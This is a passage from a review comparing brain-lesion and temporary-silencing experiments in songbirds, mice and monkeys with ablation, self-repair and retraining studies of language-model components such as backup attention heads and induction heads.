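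The drug is unlikely to have harmed the song by leaking into HVC. When the researchers injected the same dose just above Nif in five birds, closer to HVC, the song didn't change. In two birds, a third of the dose inside Nif did as much harm as the full dose.

*A sensorimotor area in the songbird brain is required for production* (2016) found the same contrast in older juveniles. Silencing Nif turned their song into babble, but after a permanent lesion the song returned within a day. When the researchers also silenced LMAN, the output of a separate circuit that drives babbling in young birds, singing stopped altogether, so the babble apparently came from that circuit.

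In an earlier study, silencing Nif in adults had no obvious effect on song. Otchy and colleagues consider that result tentative, because results from juveniles conflict with it and the amount of drug injected is uncertain. All of their own injections into Nif severely degraded the song.

### What happened in HVC

The birds in the toxin experiment didn't sing for two days, so nobody could tell whether their song had stayed intact or had broken down and recovered. To find out, Otchy and colleagues needed to destroy Nif without operating on the bird that day, while listening to it and recording from HVC.

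They implanted one electrode in Nif and others in HVC on the same side of the brain, and let the birds recover. Later, while a bird was singing, they passed a current through the Nif electrode for 30 to 40 seconds to destroy the tissue around it. They did this in 11 birds, but the current destroyed more than 80 percent of Nif in only four, and most of the analysis uses those four.

The song stopped at once and resumed after 1.3 hours on average. Some of the first vocalisations did not resemble the old song at all. The disruption was milder than under muscimol, probably because Nif on the other side still worked. HVC activity between songs fell sharply, and its pattern during songs changed greatly. Both recovered, at different speeds.

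| Measure | Nif destroyed on | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| HVC activity between songs | one side | time constant of 3.4 hours |
| Duration and noisiness of syllables | one side | no significant difference from the second day |
| Pattern of HVC activity during song | one side | within normal drift by the third day |
| Tempo of the song | one side | still slow on day 4 |
| Tempo of the song | both sides | still slow on day 7 |

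A time constant of 3.4 hours means that the shortfall shrinks to about 37 percent of its size every 3.4 hours:

$$d(t) = d_0\, e^{-t/3.4}$$

Here $d_0$ is the shortfall just after the lesion and $t$ is the time in hours. After 10.2 hours, about 5 percent of the shortfall would remain. This figure applies only to HVC's activity while the bird was silent. The activity pattern that accompanies song took days to return, and the slower tempo shows that recovery was still incomplete after a week.

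The current itself might have disturbed HVC, whether or not it destroyed Nif. All 11 birds had received the current, but seven had smaller lesions, so the effect of losing Nif could be assessed separately. The more of Nif a bird had lost, the less its HVC activity during song resembled the earlier pattern (a correlation of −0.91) and the weaker that activity was (−0.87). Lesion size thus accounts for 83 percent of the variation between birds in similarity and 76 percent in strength, which is strong evidence that the loss of Nif caused most of the change.

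The birds with damage on one side started singing again within hours, so they could have practised while they recovered. The birds that lost Nif on both sides couldn't have, because they were silent until their song was nearly normal. The evidence that HVC fails and recovers comes from the first group, while the evidence that song can return without practice comes from the second. No adult bird in the study provided both, so the account of what happened during the two silent days combines evidence from different birds.

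### How neurons could recover without practice

Otchy and colleagues suggest that HVC recovered through homeostasis. Many neurons keep their own activity within a range. A neuron that fires too rarely becomes easier to excite, and one that fires too often becomes harder to excite. This adjustment requires no information about whether the song sounds right.

To see whether such a process could restore a song, they built a model of HVC with 1,200 simulated neurons in 80 groups of 15. Each group excites the next, like a row of falling dominoes, and the song is complete if the activity reaches the last group. The voltage $V$ of each neuron follows

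$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = -g_L(V - V_L) + I_{\text{syn}} + I_{\text{Nif}} + \text{noise}$$

The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards its resting level $V_L$, which is −60 millivolts. $I_{\text{syn}}$ is the input from the previous group, and $I_{\text{Nif}}$ is the input from Nif. $C$ and $g_L$ are constants that set how quickly and how strongly the voltage responds. The neuron fires when the voltage reaches −50 millivolts.

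With the values used in the model, the Nif input raises a neuron's voltage by an average of $I_{\text{Nif}}/g_L$, or about 1 millivolt. The neuron rests about 9 millivolts below its threshold with this input and 10 millivolts below without it. This small difference matters because the activity has to pass through every group. If each group passed it on 99.9 percent of the time, 92 percent of songs would reach the end. At 99 percent, only 45 percent would. When the researchers removed the Nif input, many neurons failed to fire, and the simulated songs slowed down and often stopped early.

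They then let the neurons adjust their thresholds. A neuron that stayed silent throughout a simulated song lowered its threshold by a thousandth of a millivolt, and one that fired too much raised it by the same amount. At that rate, a neuron would need 1,000 silent songs to lower its threshold by 1 millivolt, enough to make up for the average loss of Nif input. Over several thousand simulated songs, activity in the chain regained its speed and again reached the end. Two other rules, one adjusting the neuron's response to current and the other adjusting the strength of its inputs, worked about equally well.

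Real birds with Nif lesions also sang more slowly and broke off more songs early, as the model predicts. This agreement supports the model only modestly, because the researchers chose its parameters to approximate their experimental results. They didn't measure thresholds in real HVC neurons, and they acknowledge that other mechanisms could explain the recovery.

Later work makes homeostasis more plausible. In *Unsupervised restoration of a complex learned behavior*, Wang, Torok, Duffy and colleagues (2024) silenced most of the excitatory neurons in HVC itself, about 70 percent according to Caltech's *Birds Overcome Brain Damage to Sing Again*. The song broke down, then recovered fully within two weeks. It improved substantially even in birds that the researchers prevented from singing. The neurons they hadn't silenced received more excitatory input than before, the kind of adjustment that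 the model of Otchy and colleagues assumes. The Caltech researchers suspect that HVC replays the song during sleep, so neurons could adjust to it while the bird is silent.

### How far the finding reaches

The finch experiments show that a skill can fail during an acute inactivation because silencing one area temporarily stops another from working. The failure alone therefore can't show that the silenced area stores the skill or computes any part of it. Neurologists already called the temporary effects of brain damage on distant areas diaschisis, but they understood the causes poorly. In *Complications of Brain Manipulations*, Williams quotes Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved in the study, as saying that such effects had "never been shown so explicitly".

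The evidence in rats is less direct. Their behavior broke down during brief silencing but survived a lesion, which fits the same explanation. However, no one recorded a second area failing and then recovering in the rats, as Otchy and colleagues did in the birds.

The experiments also can't show how often acute inactivation misleads. Otchy and colleagues chose motor cortex and Nif because earlier lesion studies had found that these skills survive without them. That made the two areas useful for finding an off-target effect, but they don't represent brain areas in general. If researchers silenced a randomly chosen area and a skill failed, the skill might well need that area.

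Otchy and colleagues conclude that Nif and motor cortex only keep other areas working (a permissive role) and don't supply information or computation that these skills use (an instructive role). That conclusion depends on how one interprets the recovery. *A sensorimotor area in the songbird brain is required for production* reports a similar recovery in juveniles but concludes that Nif normally helps drive the song and that the rest of the song system compensates once Nif is gone.

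## Does recovery after a lesion show that a region was never needed?

Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) doubt that recovery from a lesion is a reliable sign that an area is permissive, because other circuits could probably take over from an instructive area too. They discuss this in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of research on auditory cortex. Their doubt concerns a version of the argument that the experiments on rats and finches suggest, which is that silencing an area exaggerates its role and recovery after a lesion shows its true role.

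A permissive area only keeps other areas working, perhaps by sending steady excitation that keeps a second area sensitive enough to respond. An instructive area supplies something the task uses. Suppose an animal reports a light whenever the input to a neuron reaches 10. Area A always supplies 4. Area B supplies 7 when the light is on and 3 when it is off, so the total is 11 or 7 and the animal is always right. Silencing A lowers the totals to 7 and 3, and the animal never reports the light. If the neuron then lowers its threshold from 10 to 6, the animal is right again without any practice. Area A was permissive, much like the attention head that always adds the same vector. If A had instead supplied the 7 or 3 and B the constant 4, silencing A would have left an input of 4 whether the light was on or off. No change of threshold could have helped, and the animal would have needed another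 source of information about the light.

Recovery after a lesion therefore has at least three possible explanations. The area may have played no part in the task, in which case the early deficit came from the surgery or from damage elsewhere. Another area may have recalibrated, as HVC seems to have done in the finches. Or the animal may have switched to another route that carries the information it needs. A lesion alone can't distinguish recalibration from a switch, because researchers can't put the tissue back and test the animal again.

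### Silencing visual cortex in three stages

Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, avoided this problem by silencing an area long enough to imitate a lesion and then letting it work again. They studied the primary visual cortex (V1) in mice, which is the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Thirsty mice licked a spout when they saw a striped patch, whose contrast varied from trial to trial. They measured the detection threshold, the contrast at which a mouse's response rate was halfway between its lowest and highest levels; a higher threshold means worse detection.

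They first confirmed that the two usual methods give conflicting results. Briefly silencing V1 greatly raised the threshold in ten mice. Removing V1 in seven others also raised it, but within 7 to 10 days these mice regained much of what they had lost. Removing an area that processes touch did far less harm, so the surgery itself wasn't the main cause of the deficit.

In 13 further mice, they silenced V1 with light in three stages:

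1. For six daily sessions, the light came on for about two seconds in a third of the trials.
2. For six more sessions, it stayed on throughout, which was about an hour a day.
3. The researchers then went back to brief silencing and analysed four sessions of it.

V1 worked normally between sessions. Each explanation of recovery predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Brief silencing | Whole-session silencing | Brief silencing again |
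|---|---|---|---|
| V1 plays no part | no harm | no harm | no harm |
| Another area recalibrates and stays that way | harm | harm, then recovery | no harm |
| The mouse switches routes for good | harm | harm, then recovery | no harm |
| The mouse uses another route only while V1 is unavailable | harm | harm, then recovery | harm |

The mice followed the last pattern. Brief silencing severely impaired detection, but the mice recovered under whole-session silencing. By the sixth day of continuous light, their threshold wasn't significantly different from their later threshold on trials without light. They may have recovered as early as the first full day, but the paper's text and figure legend give conflicting p-values for that comparison. When the researchers returned to brief silencing, the deficit reappeared within half a session. By the fourth full session, it was about as large as at the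 end of the first stage.

Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is instructive and is the default route for this task, even though mice can largely do without it. When V1 has been unavailable for long enough, the mice use another source of information. Once V1 works again, they return to relying on it and fail whenever it briefly stops working.

### Could another area have recalibrated?

If another area had permanently recalibrated, briefly silencing V1 in the third stage should not have hurt performance. In the example with areas A and B, once the threshold is lowered to 6, the animal responds correctly when A is silent but makes mistakes when A is active, because the total is then 7 even without a light. The mice did the opposite, performing well with V1 active and badly without it.

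A recalibration might instead have worn off overnight, while V1 was working. Quintana and colleagues reply that it would also have worn off every night during the second stage, so the mice would have started each session badly. The researchers found instead that the hit rate in the first fifth of a session was about the same as at the end of the previous one (p = 0.82).

This check could miss a very fast recalibration. A fifth of an average session is about 11 minutes, and the light came on before the session began, so there would be no dip if an area adjusted within a minute or two. Better evidence against such fast recalibration comes from the day the researchers switched from brief to continuous silencing. V1 was silent for half of that session, which should have been long enough for an area that could adjust within minutes to do so. Yet on average the mice did not do significantly better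 than under brief silencing.

The silencing was also incomplete. In recordings from three mice, 40 minutes of light reduced V1's activity by 76 percent on average, so the mice could have learned to use V1's remaining activity instead of switching to another area. The recovery after lesions shows that another route exists, but not that the silenced mice used it. V1 would be instructive in either case, so the incomplete silencing weakens the claim that the mice switched areas more than the claim that V1 is instructive.

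### Recovery that depends on practice

Practice mattered for mice that had lost barrel cortex, the area that receives touch signals from the whiskers. It has a small column of tissue, called a barrel, for each large whisker. In *Sensation, movement and learning in the absence of barrel cortex*, Hong, Lacefield and colleagues (2018) trained mice to feel for a pole with one whisker and release a lever when they touched it. Silencing or removing barrel cortex impaired detection, though the mice still did better than chance. They also moved the whisker less vigorously and needed a firmer touch before they responded.

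Eleven mice with lesions returned to the task after a day. They did badly throughout the first session and were back to normal in the second. Eight others rested for three days and also did badly in their first session before recovering, so time alone had not restored the skill.

Neither recalibration nor relearning fits these results easily. A recalibration like the one proposed for the finches should have been under way during the three days of rest. Relearning should have been gradual, but the mice with one day's rest showed no improvement within the first session and then recovered abruptly. Hong and colleagues think the lesion may have temporarily disrupted other areas that are mainly responsible for performing the task, though they don't rule out that barrel cortex and those areas are redundant. An area may readjust only while the animal is using it for the task, which would explain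 both the need for practice and the sudden recovery.

Other areas can handle this task. Mice that lost barrel cortex before training learned it about as fast as intact mice, and a similar share of each group succeeded (9 of 14 and 11 of 17). When the damage extended into the striatum, trained mice did not recover. But none of this shows that an intact mouse does the task without using its barrel cortex.

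The same cortex can be replaceable for one task and much harder to replace for another. Ryan, Laughton and colleagues (2022), in *Columnar Lesions in Barrel Cortex Persistently Degrade Object Location Discrimination Performance*, used a laser to destroy only one or two barrels, usually within half an hour of the test. The laser passed through a window already in the skull, so the mice had no surgery to recover from. Seven mice had to lick if a pole stood in one range of positions but not if it stood in another. When the whisker touched the pole, their accuracy fell from 74 to 62 percent and was 60 percent two days later. The mice had begun to lick at almost any touch.

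When the researchers changed the task so that any touch was a reason to lick, the same mice immediately scored 89 percent. In mice trained only to detect the pole, similar lesions lowered accuracy from 87 to 82 percent, and the deficit soon disappeared. Other areas can apparently signal that a touch occurred, but not where it occurred, or not well enough. Ryan and colleagues call the location deficit permanent, but their evidence doesn't show this because they followed it for only three days before changing the task.

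Barrel cortex seems to matter little for some tasks. In *A rapid whisker-based decision underlying skilled locomotion in mice*, Warren, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had mice run on a wheel and step over obstacles. In the dark, the mice needed their whiskers to do this, but lesions of barrel cortex had very little effect. Warren and colleagues think mice choose how to step using areas below the cortex.

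Suddenly silencing a brain area doesn't always disrupt the rest of the brain enough to impair behaviour. In *Medial prefrontal cortex encodes but is not required to generate goal-directed actions* (2026), researchers silenced an area at the front of the brain while six mice learned to avoid a threat, and the mice learned as fast as controls.

### When the other hemisphere takes over

In some experiments, researchers have identified the area that takes over. Sato, Itokazu and colleagues (2019), in *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*, trained mice to look towards a small lamp. They then silenced a motor area on one side of the brain for one second at a time. This area mainly controls eye movements towards the opposite side.

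On the first day, the mice made the required movement within that second in 7 percent of trials with silencing and 40 percent without. After about six days, the figures were 45 and 53 percent, and the difference was no longer significant. In six mice, the researchers also recorded from the matching area in the other hemisphere. Among 190 neurons there with a preferred direction, the number that preferred the recovered direction rose from 18 to 69, and the number that preferred the other direction fell from 78 to 40.

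They then silenced both sides in four mice that had recovered. The share of movements made in time fell from 56 to 19 percent, close to the 10 percent these mice had managed on their first day. Silencing one side had not previously significantly affected movements towards that side, so the second hemisphere had probably taken on a new role. But in the barrel cortex experiment, removing the opposite barrel cortex after recovery did not bring the deficit back, so the replacement there must lie elsewhere.

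The eye-movement result complicates the three-stage design. These mice recovered even though the silencing was brief and occurred on only some trials, while the mice in the V1 experiment remained impaired under a similar schedule. Brief silencing repeated over several days can evidently cause an animal's brain to reorganise. Researchers who averaged the results from the whole week would therefore underestimate what the area did on the first day.

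### Why a lesion can do less harm than silencing

When a lesion has only a mild effect, the usual explanation is that the animal had time to recover. O'Sullivan, Weible and Wehr (2019), in *Auditory Cortex Contributes to Discrimination of Pure Tones*, tested this by shortening the time between lesion and test. They taught mice to tell a low tone from a high one. Silencing auditory cortex during the tone lowered accuracy from 90 to 75 percent in nine mice. In five other mice, the researchers destroyed much of the area through electrodes already in place and tested the animals about four hours later. Their accuracy was 96 percent both before and after the lesion.

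The mice did not recover during silencing, even when it lasted four hours. If they needed only a few hours to find another route, they should have recovered then too. O'Sullivan and colleagues suggest that injury itself triggers a rapid compensation that silencing does not.

Two simpler explanations are possible. The lesions destroyed only 57 percent of auditory cortex on average, while the light reached all of its maps of sound frequency, so the surviving tissue may have been enough. The silencing was also partial, since the pulsed light used for long periods only halved the neurons' resting activity, from 1.8 to 0.9 spikes a second. Slonina and colleagues point out that other areas may treat this leftover activity as valid input even when it no longer reflects the sound. Destroyed tissue sends no such signal. In ablation terms, silencing would then cause spoofing as well as deletion, and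 keeping the light on for longer wouldn't help.

Lee, Weissenberger and colleagues (2024), in *Midbrain encodes sound detection behavior without auditory cortex*, found the same conflict in a simpler task, detecting a click. Silencing auditory cortex with light impaired detection in three mice, although the experiment did not control for the effect of the light itself. But seven mice that lost the area before training learned as quickly as nine intact mice and were equally sensitive to faint clicks. In both groups, the researchers could also tell from the activity of midbrain neurons whether a mouse had detected the click, though less accurately in the mice with lesions. The midbrain can therefore carry this information without auditory cortex.

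The conflict varies by species and task. The table shows how Slonina and colleagues grade the deficits in studies that affected primary auditory cortex, usually along with neighbouring areas.

| Task | Lesion, primates | Lesion, carnivores | Lesion, rodents | Temporary silencing, rodents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a sound | moderate | mild | none | mild to severe |
| Telling pure tones apart | moderate | moderate | none to mild | mild to severe |
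| Telling natural sounds apart | severe | severe | moderate | mild to moderate |

The rule that silencing looks worse than a lesion holds in rodents for the two simple tasks, but not for natural sounds, where lesions did at least as much harm. These grades come from different laboratories and methods, so small differences between them mean little. Still, the pattern makes sense if other parts of the brain can extract a single feature such as pitch but can't combine many features over time.

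The effects of a lesion differ between species partly because the species hear differently. Lesions of auditory cortex severely impair the ability of cats, ferrets and monkeys to locate a sound, but leave it intact in rats. Slonina and colleagues suggest that rats and mice have only one of the two cues that come from comparing the sound at each ear, which makes locating a sound simpler for them. An area that one species can do without may therefore be essential in another.

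### How lesions exaggerate an area's role

Lesions can also make an area look more important than it is. Quintana and colleagues found that the mice that had lost V1 had also lost many neurons in the part of the thalamus that relays visual signals to V1. Either loss could have caused the lasting part of the deficit. Slonina and colleagues describe similar degeneration after lesions of auditory cortex, and warn that a lesion can also damage the blood supply to nearby tissue.

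Lesions can also destroy fibres that merely pass through or beneath an area. *A robust role for motor cortex* (2023) notes that many researchers still cut, heat or suck out tissue, which can destroy such fibres, while some toxins kill the neurons in an area and spare the fibres. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, describe how much this difference changed the understanding of orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes. Monkeys that lost it through suction had trouble learning when a choice stopped being rewarded, but monkeys that lost it through a toxin did not. Researchers then suctioned out a narrow strip to cut the passing fibres while leaving most of the area in place, and the problem returned. Cutting the fibres had caused the deficit that researchers had attributed to losing the cortex.

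Bell and Bultitude describe a similar case in memory research. Suction lesions of the amygdala and hippocampus together severely impaired recognition memory in monkeys, so it seemed to depend on those two structures. But surgeons couldn't reach them without damaging the cortex nearby. Removing that cortex alone caused similar deficits, and toxin lesions confined to the amygdala and hippocampus caused none.

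A lesion can also affect distant areas for a long time. *Deficits in Behavioral Functions of Intact Barrel Cortex* describes rats that lost barrel cortex on one side and then had to cross a gap using whiskers that send their signals to the intact side. One week after the lesion, the widest gap they would cross was 9 percent narrower than before the lesion, and after ten weeks it was 16 percent narrower. HVC recovered within days of losing its input from Nif, but this experiment shows that a connected area doesn't always recover. So waiting before the test doesn't guarantee that the remaining deficit reflects only what the lost tissue did.

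### What is normally used, and what can't be replaced

Slonina and colleagues suggest that temporary silencing shows more clearly what an area is normally involved in, as distinct from what it is strictly necessary for. A lasting deficit after a clean lesion is evidence that the area is necessary. On this view the V1 results don't conflict, because mice normally use V1 to detect contrast but can mostly compensate for its loss.

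Brief silencing and lesions each need a further check. Silencing an area once can show that it is normally involved, but not whether it supplies information or keeps another area working. Using brief silencing again after recovery, as in the three-stage design, helps to separate these two roles. Whether an animal can compensate for a lesioned area depends on the task, how much time and practice the animal has had, and which other areas are intact.

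The last condition matters most when two areas can compensate for each other's loss. In monkeys, both the frontal eye field, an area of cortex, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, can trigger rapid eye movements. Bell and Bultitude report that destroying either one impairs these movements only briefly, while destroying both impairs them persistently. But when researchers temporarily silenced the superior colliculus, stimulating the frontal eye field produced eye movements in only about half of cases, and the eyes landed less consistently than usual. In an intact monkey, the frontal eye field evidently works partly through the superior colliculus and takes time to adapt to its loss. Someone who destroyed the two areas one at a time, and tested the monkeys only after they had recovered, would wrongly conclude that neither area mattered.

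## Can a network make up for a missing part, as a brain can?

A trained language model can partly make up for a missing part within a single run, while its weights stay the same. It can also make up for a loss over a longer period, more like the days that the finches, mice and monkeys had for recovery, but only if someone retrains it.

### Self-repair within a single run

McGrath and colleagues measured the importance of each attention layer in two ways, using 1,209 prompts about facts. A layer's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the score of the predicted word, with every other component held fixed. Its total effect is how far the score falls when the researchers ablate the layer and let later components respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also deprives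 later components of an input.

Later components made up for much of the loss. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, layer 20 added more to the score than usual. Late MLP layers, which often lower the score of the predicted word, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues call the increased contribution from other attention layers the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

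Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads in GPT-2 small came from dropout, a training method that switches off random activations so that a network can't depend too heavily on any of them. But McGrath and colleagues studied a model trained without dropout. They guess that ordinary training may sometimes break a component by accident, which would also reward networks that can work without it.

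Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single heads and on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right word's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. They found self-repair in many later heads across several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from one word to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the original loss, so the model did better without the head.

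Part of the effect comes from layer normalisation. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so ablating the head makes the stream shorter. Normalisation then divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. For a head with no other components after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

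where $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation. Suppose the right word has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$. A 2 percent change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

Among the words where one head of Pythia-160M mattered most, the ratio was above 1 for 91 percent under resampling, 99 percent under mean ablation and 100 percent under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average.

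Self-repair makes an ablated part look less important than it is, so ablation ranks such parts too low. Rushing and Nanda don't think this ruins the search for circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, and they stay near the top even when self-repair hides much of their effect. A search is more likely to wrongly include or leave out components near the cut-off.

### Backups or counterweights?

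Some self-repair needs no backup. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds 1 to a logit and a later component that responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Zeroing the earlier component leaves the later one with nothing to cancel, so it stops subtracting and the logit falls by only 0.3.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works this way. They asked four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. They changed these neurons' values in steps, from those on one statement to those on a matching statement with the opposite answer. At each step, they measured how much each of 81 later directions helped or hurt the verdict.

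For 68 of the directions, the contribution changed in proportion to the signal from the main neurons. As that signal weakened, 16 of them supported the verdict less, and the other 52, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, supported it more (or opposed it less). If a backup switched on only after a loss, its contribution would have stayed flat and then jumped. Lines fitted to three steps predicted two intermediate steps fairly well, which is good evidence that the response is gradual, though another smooth curve might also fit. Counterweights may be less common elsewhere, because the evidence covers one task and one answer word, and the researchers chose directions that promote or suppress words related to truth.

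They place every replacement value $v$ on a single scale, which they call the dose:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint between the component's activations on the two matched inputs, and $\Delta$ is its activation on the other input minus its activation on this one. The intact component has a dose of 1, a swap with the matched input gives −1, and 0 means that no signal remains. In the first toy network from the comparison of ablation methods, the component outputs 11 or 9, so mean ablation sets it to 10, a dose of 0. Zero ablation gives a dose of −10 when the component would have output 11, and +10 when it would have output 9. The signal becomes ten times as large in both cases and is reversed in the first, and any counterweight would respond to that.

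Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the response that the researchers checked in these experiments. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 30 percent estimate, because swapping a neuron's value for its value on a matched statement may not shorten the stream the way removing a head does.

The indirect object circuit also fits a gradual account. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the eight backup heads already added 0.57 to the right name's lead in the intact model. When the researchers ablated the three name mover heads, the backups added 1.68, and the lead fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The backups contributed more as more name movers were ablated. Holding the backups at their normal output lowered the lead by a further 0.57. Whether we call these heads backups or counterweights, an experimenter who ablates only the name movers will underestimate the name movers' contribution.

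### Finding backups by ablating the main part first

Ablating heads one at a time can also miss the backups themselves. Suppose a network outputs

$$y = q + (1 - q)\,b$$

where $q$ is 1 while the main part works and 0 when it is ablated, and $b$ is the output of a backup that is normally 1. While $q = 1$, changing $b$ has no effect, so the backup looks just like a part that does nothing. Once $q = 0$, the output depends entirely on $b$. *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore measures the effect of ablating each head twice, once in the intact network and once with the main heads already ablated, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows.

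The researchers tested this on GPT-2 small. The three name movers were the main heads, and the 141 others included the eight known backups. The table gives the AUROC for ranking the backups above the remaining heads.

| Replacement value | Single ablation | Growth after ablating the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Resample | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Gaussian | 0.699 | 0.963 |

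The replacement value matters much less here than ablating the main heads first. The result also depends on ablating the right heads. When the researchers instead ablated sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, worse than guessing.

The high scores need qualification. The researcher must already know the main heads, and zero ablation ranked only four of the eight backups among the top eight heads. The reference labels came from a similar experiment, in which Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers and looked for heads whose contribution changed. A simple measure of which heads tend to be active with the name movers scored 0.93 without any ablation, although the heads it selected were worse at reproducing the effect of ablating the known backups.

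Some evidence besides the labels supports the method. When the researchers removed the name movers from both the full model and a circuit without backups, the effects differed by 0.47. Adding the top eight heads to the circuit reduced this difference to 0.24. In tests on four kinds of circuit, heads with higher scores tended to do more of the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method seems useful for finding candidates, which researchers should then test directly.

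### Which brain experiment does each ablation resemble?

When the weights are fixed, self-repair happens within a single run and does not carry over to the next, so every ablation is acute, no matter how many times the researcher repeats it. The following comparison with brain experiments is an inference from how the methods work, not an experimental result.

| Network intervention | Closest brain experiment |
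|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Silencing an area briefly, which removes both its signals and its constant drive |
| Mean ablation | Silencing the area while supplying its average output artificially |
| Optimal ablation | Silencing the area while supplying whichever constant output helps performance most |
| Retraining with the part held ablated | Destroying the area and letting the animal practise |

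Silencing Nif took away the steady input that kept HVC working, so zero ablation is its closest match. Mean ablation would correspond to silencing Nif while an electrode kept HVC's input at its usual average. The song should survive this if Nif supplied only a constant input.

Optimal ablation goes a step further, because its constant can do some of the work of a recalibration. Suppose a later neuron becomes active when $w \cdot h > b$, where $h$ is the residual stream, $w$ holds the neuron's input weights and $b$ is its threshold. If we ignore normalisation, adding a constant vector $a$ to the stream changes the condition to

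$$w \cdot h > b - w \cdot a$$

This has the same effect as lowering the threshold by $w \cdot a$. In the earlier example of an animal that reports a light, adding a constant 4 would have made up for the loss of area A just as well as lowering the threshold from 10 to 6. But a network has only one such vector for all its later neurons. In GPT-2 small, the vector has 768 numbers while each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, so the vector can't set every threshold independently, whereas each neuron in the model of HVC adjusted its own.

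Unlike a brain, a network with fixed weights has no homeostasis, so its performance after an ablation does not improve with repeated runs. The search for an optimal constant also uses the network's performance on the task, whereas the neurons in the HVC model adjusted without any information about whether the song was right. In this respect, optimal ablation is closer to a very restricted form of practice.

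Ablations are also exactly reversible, unlike lesions, and a researcher can compare two copies of a network that differ only in the ablation. Within a run, information in a transformer flows mostly one way, from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier words to later ones, so ablating a part can't change that part's own inputs, as silencing a brain area can, until the model writes a word and reads it back. McGrath and colleagues point out that researchers know every connection in a network and can read every activation, but that the individual numbers have no obvious meaning.

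### Three substitutes for a chronic lesion

To imitate a chronic lesion, a researcher must let the network adjust and decide how much of it may change. The most limited option is to keep the part ablated and refit only the biases and normalisation scales of later layers. This changes each neuron's threshold separately but leaves the connections between components unchanged. The closest counterpart of homeostasis would be to restore each neuron's usual average activation without using the right answers. Even this could activate a normally silent neuron and open a hidden pathway.

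A researcher can also fine-tune many or all of the remaining weights. This resembles a lesion followed by practice, provided that the part stays ablated throughout, because training could otherwise restore it. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, takes an intermediate approach and retrains either just the component that connects the two or that component and the language model.

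The most drastic option is to train a network without the part from the start. This resembles the experiment in which rats lost motor cortex before they had learned the lever task. It tests whether the rest of the network can learn the skill, not whether a trained network depends on the part.

Two studies of induction heads are close to this last option. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. These heads appear suddenly during training, just as models get better at using their context, so researchers suspected that many kinds of learning from examples in a prompt depended on them.

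In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a loss that excluded every word an induction head could have predicted, nearly a third of the text. It was 66 percent less accurate at repeating random sequences than a normally trained model of the same size. Yet on 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming a country's capital after seeing a few examples, it scored 19.5 percent on average, compared with 20.6 percent for the normal model. With examples that happened to contain the answer removed, it scored 22.1 percent and the normal model scored 15.1 percent.

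Losing training data didn't by itself cause the drop in copying. A quarter of the way through training, a model that skipped the same number of randomly chosen words repeated sequences almost as well as the normal model (93.5 against 93.7 percent), while the model that skipped copyable words scored 13.3 percent. But the model that skipped copyable words still had some induction heads, though fewer and weaker, so the study tests how well a model learns with less copying rather than no copying.

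In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test by keeping heads ablated throughout training. Their network had two layers of attention heads and had to label an image after seeing one labelled example from each of two classes. The trained network had several induction heads in its second layer and was right 99.99 percent of the time. Ablating any one of these heads lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point. Accuracy was about 98 percent both when the strongest head was the only one left in that layer and when it was the only one removed.

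They then trained new networks with just one active head in the second layer. Whichever head they kept, the network learned the task almost perfectly, though somewhat later. No particular head was necessary, even though the fully trained network relied on one more than the others. Larger models have similar redundancy. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) mean-ablated the five strongest induction heads in each of several models, which removed between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of the benefit the models got from repetition.

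### What happens when researchers remove parts and retrain

Most evidence on retraining comes from pruning, in which engineers delete parts of a network to make it smaller. They usually want good performance rather than an explanation of the original network, but their results show how much a network can recover and which controls an experiment needs.

Extra training can improve a model whether or not anything is missing, so *Rescuing Your Pruning* (2026) gives an unpruned model the same training as the pruned one. It divides the loss from pruning into a mismatch, which retraining can repair because the other layers adapt, and a remainder that mainly reflects lost information. This resembles the distinction between spoofing and deletion, although the study removes parts of the image input rather than model components.

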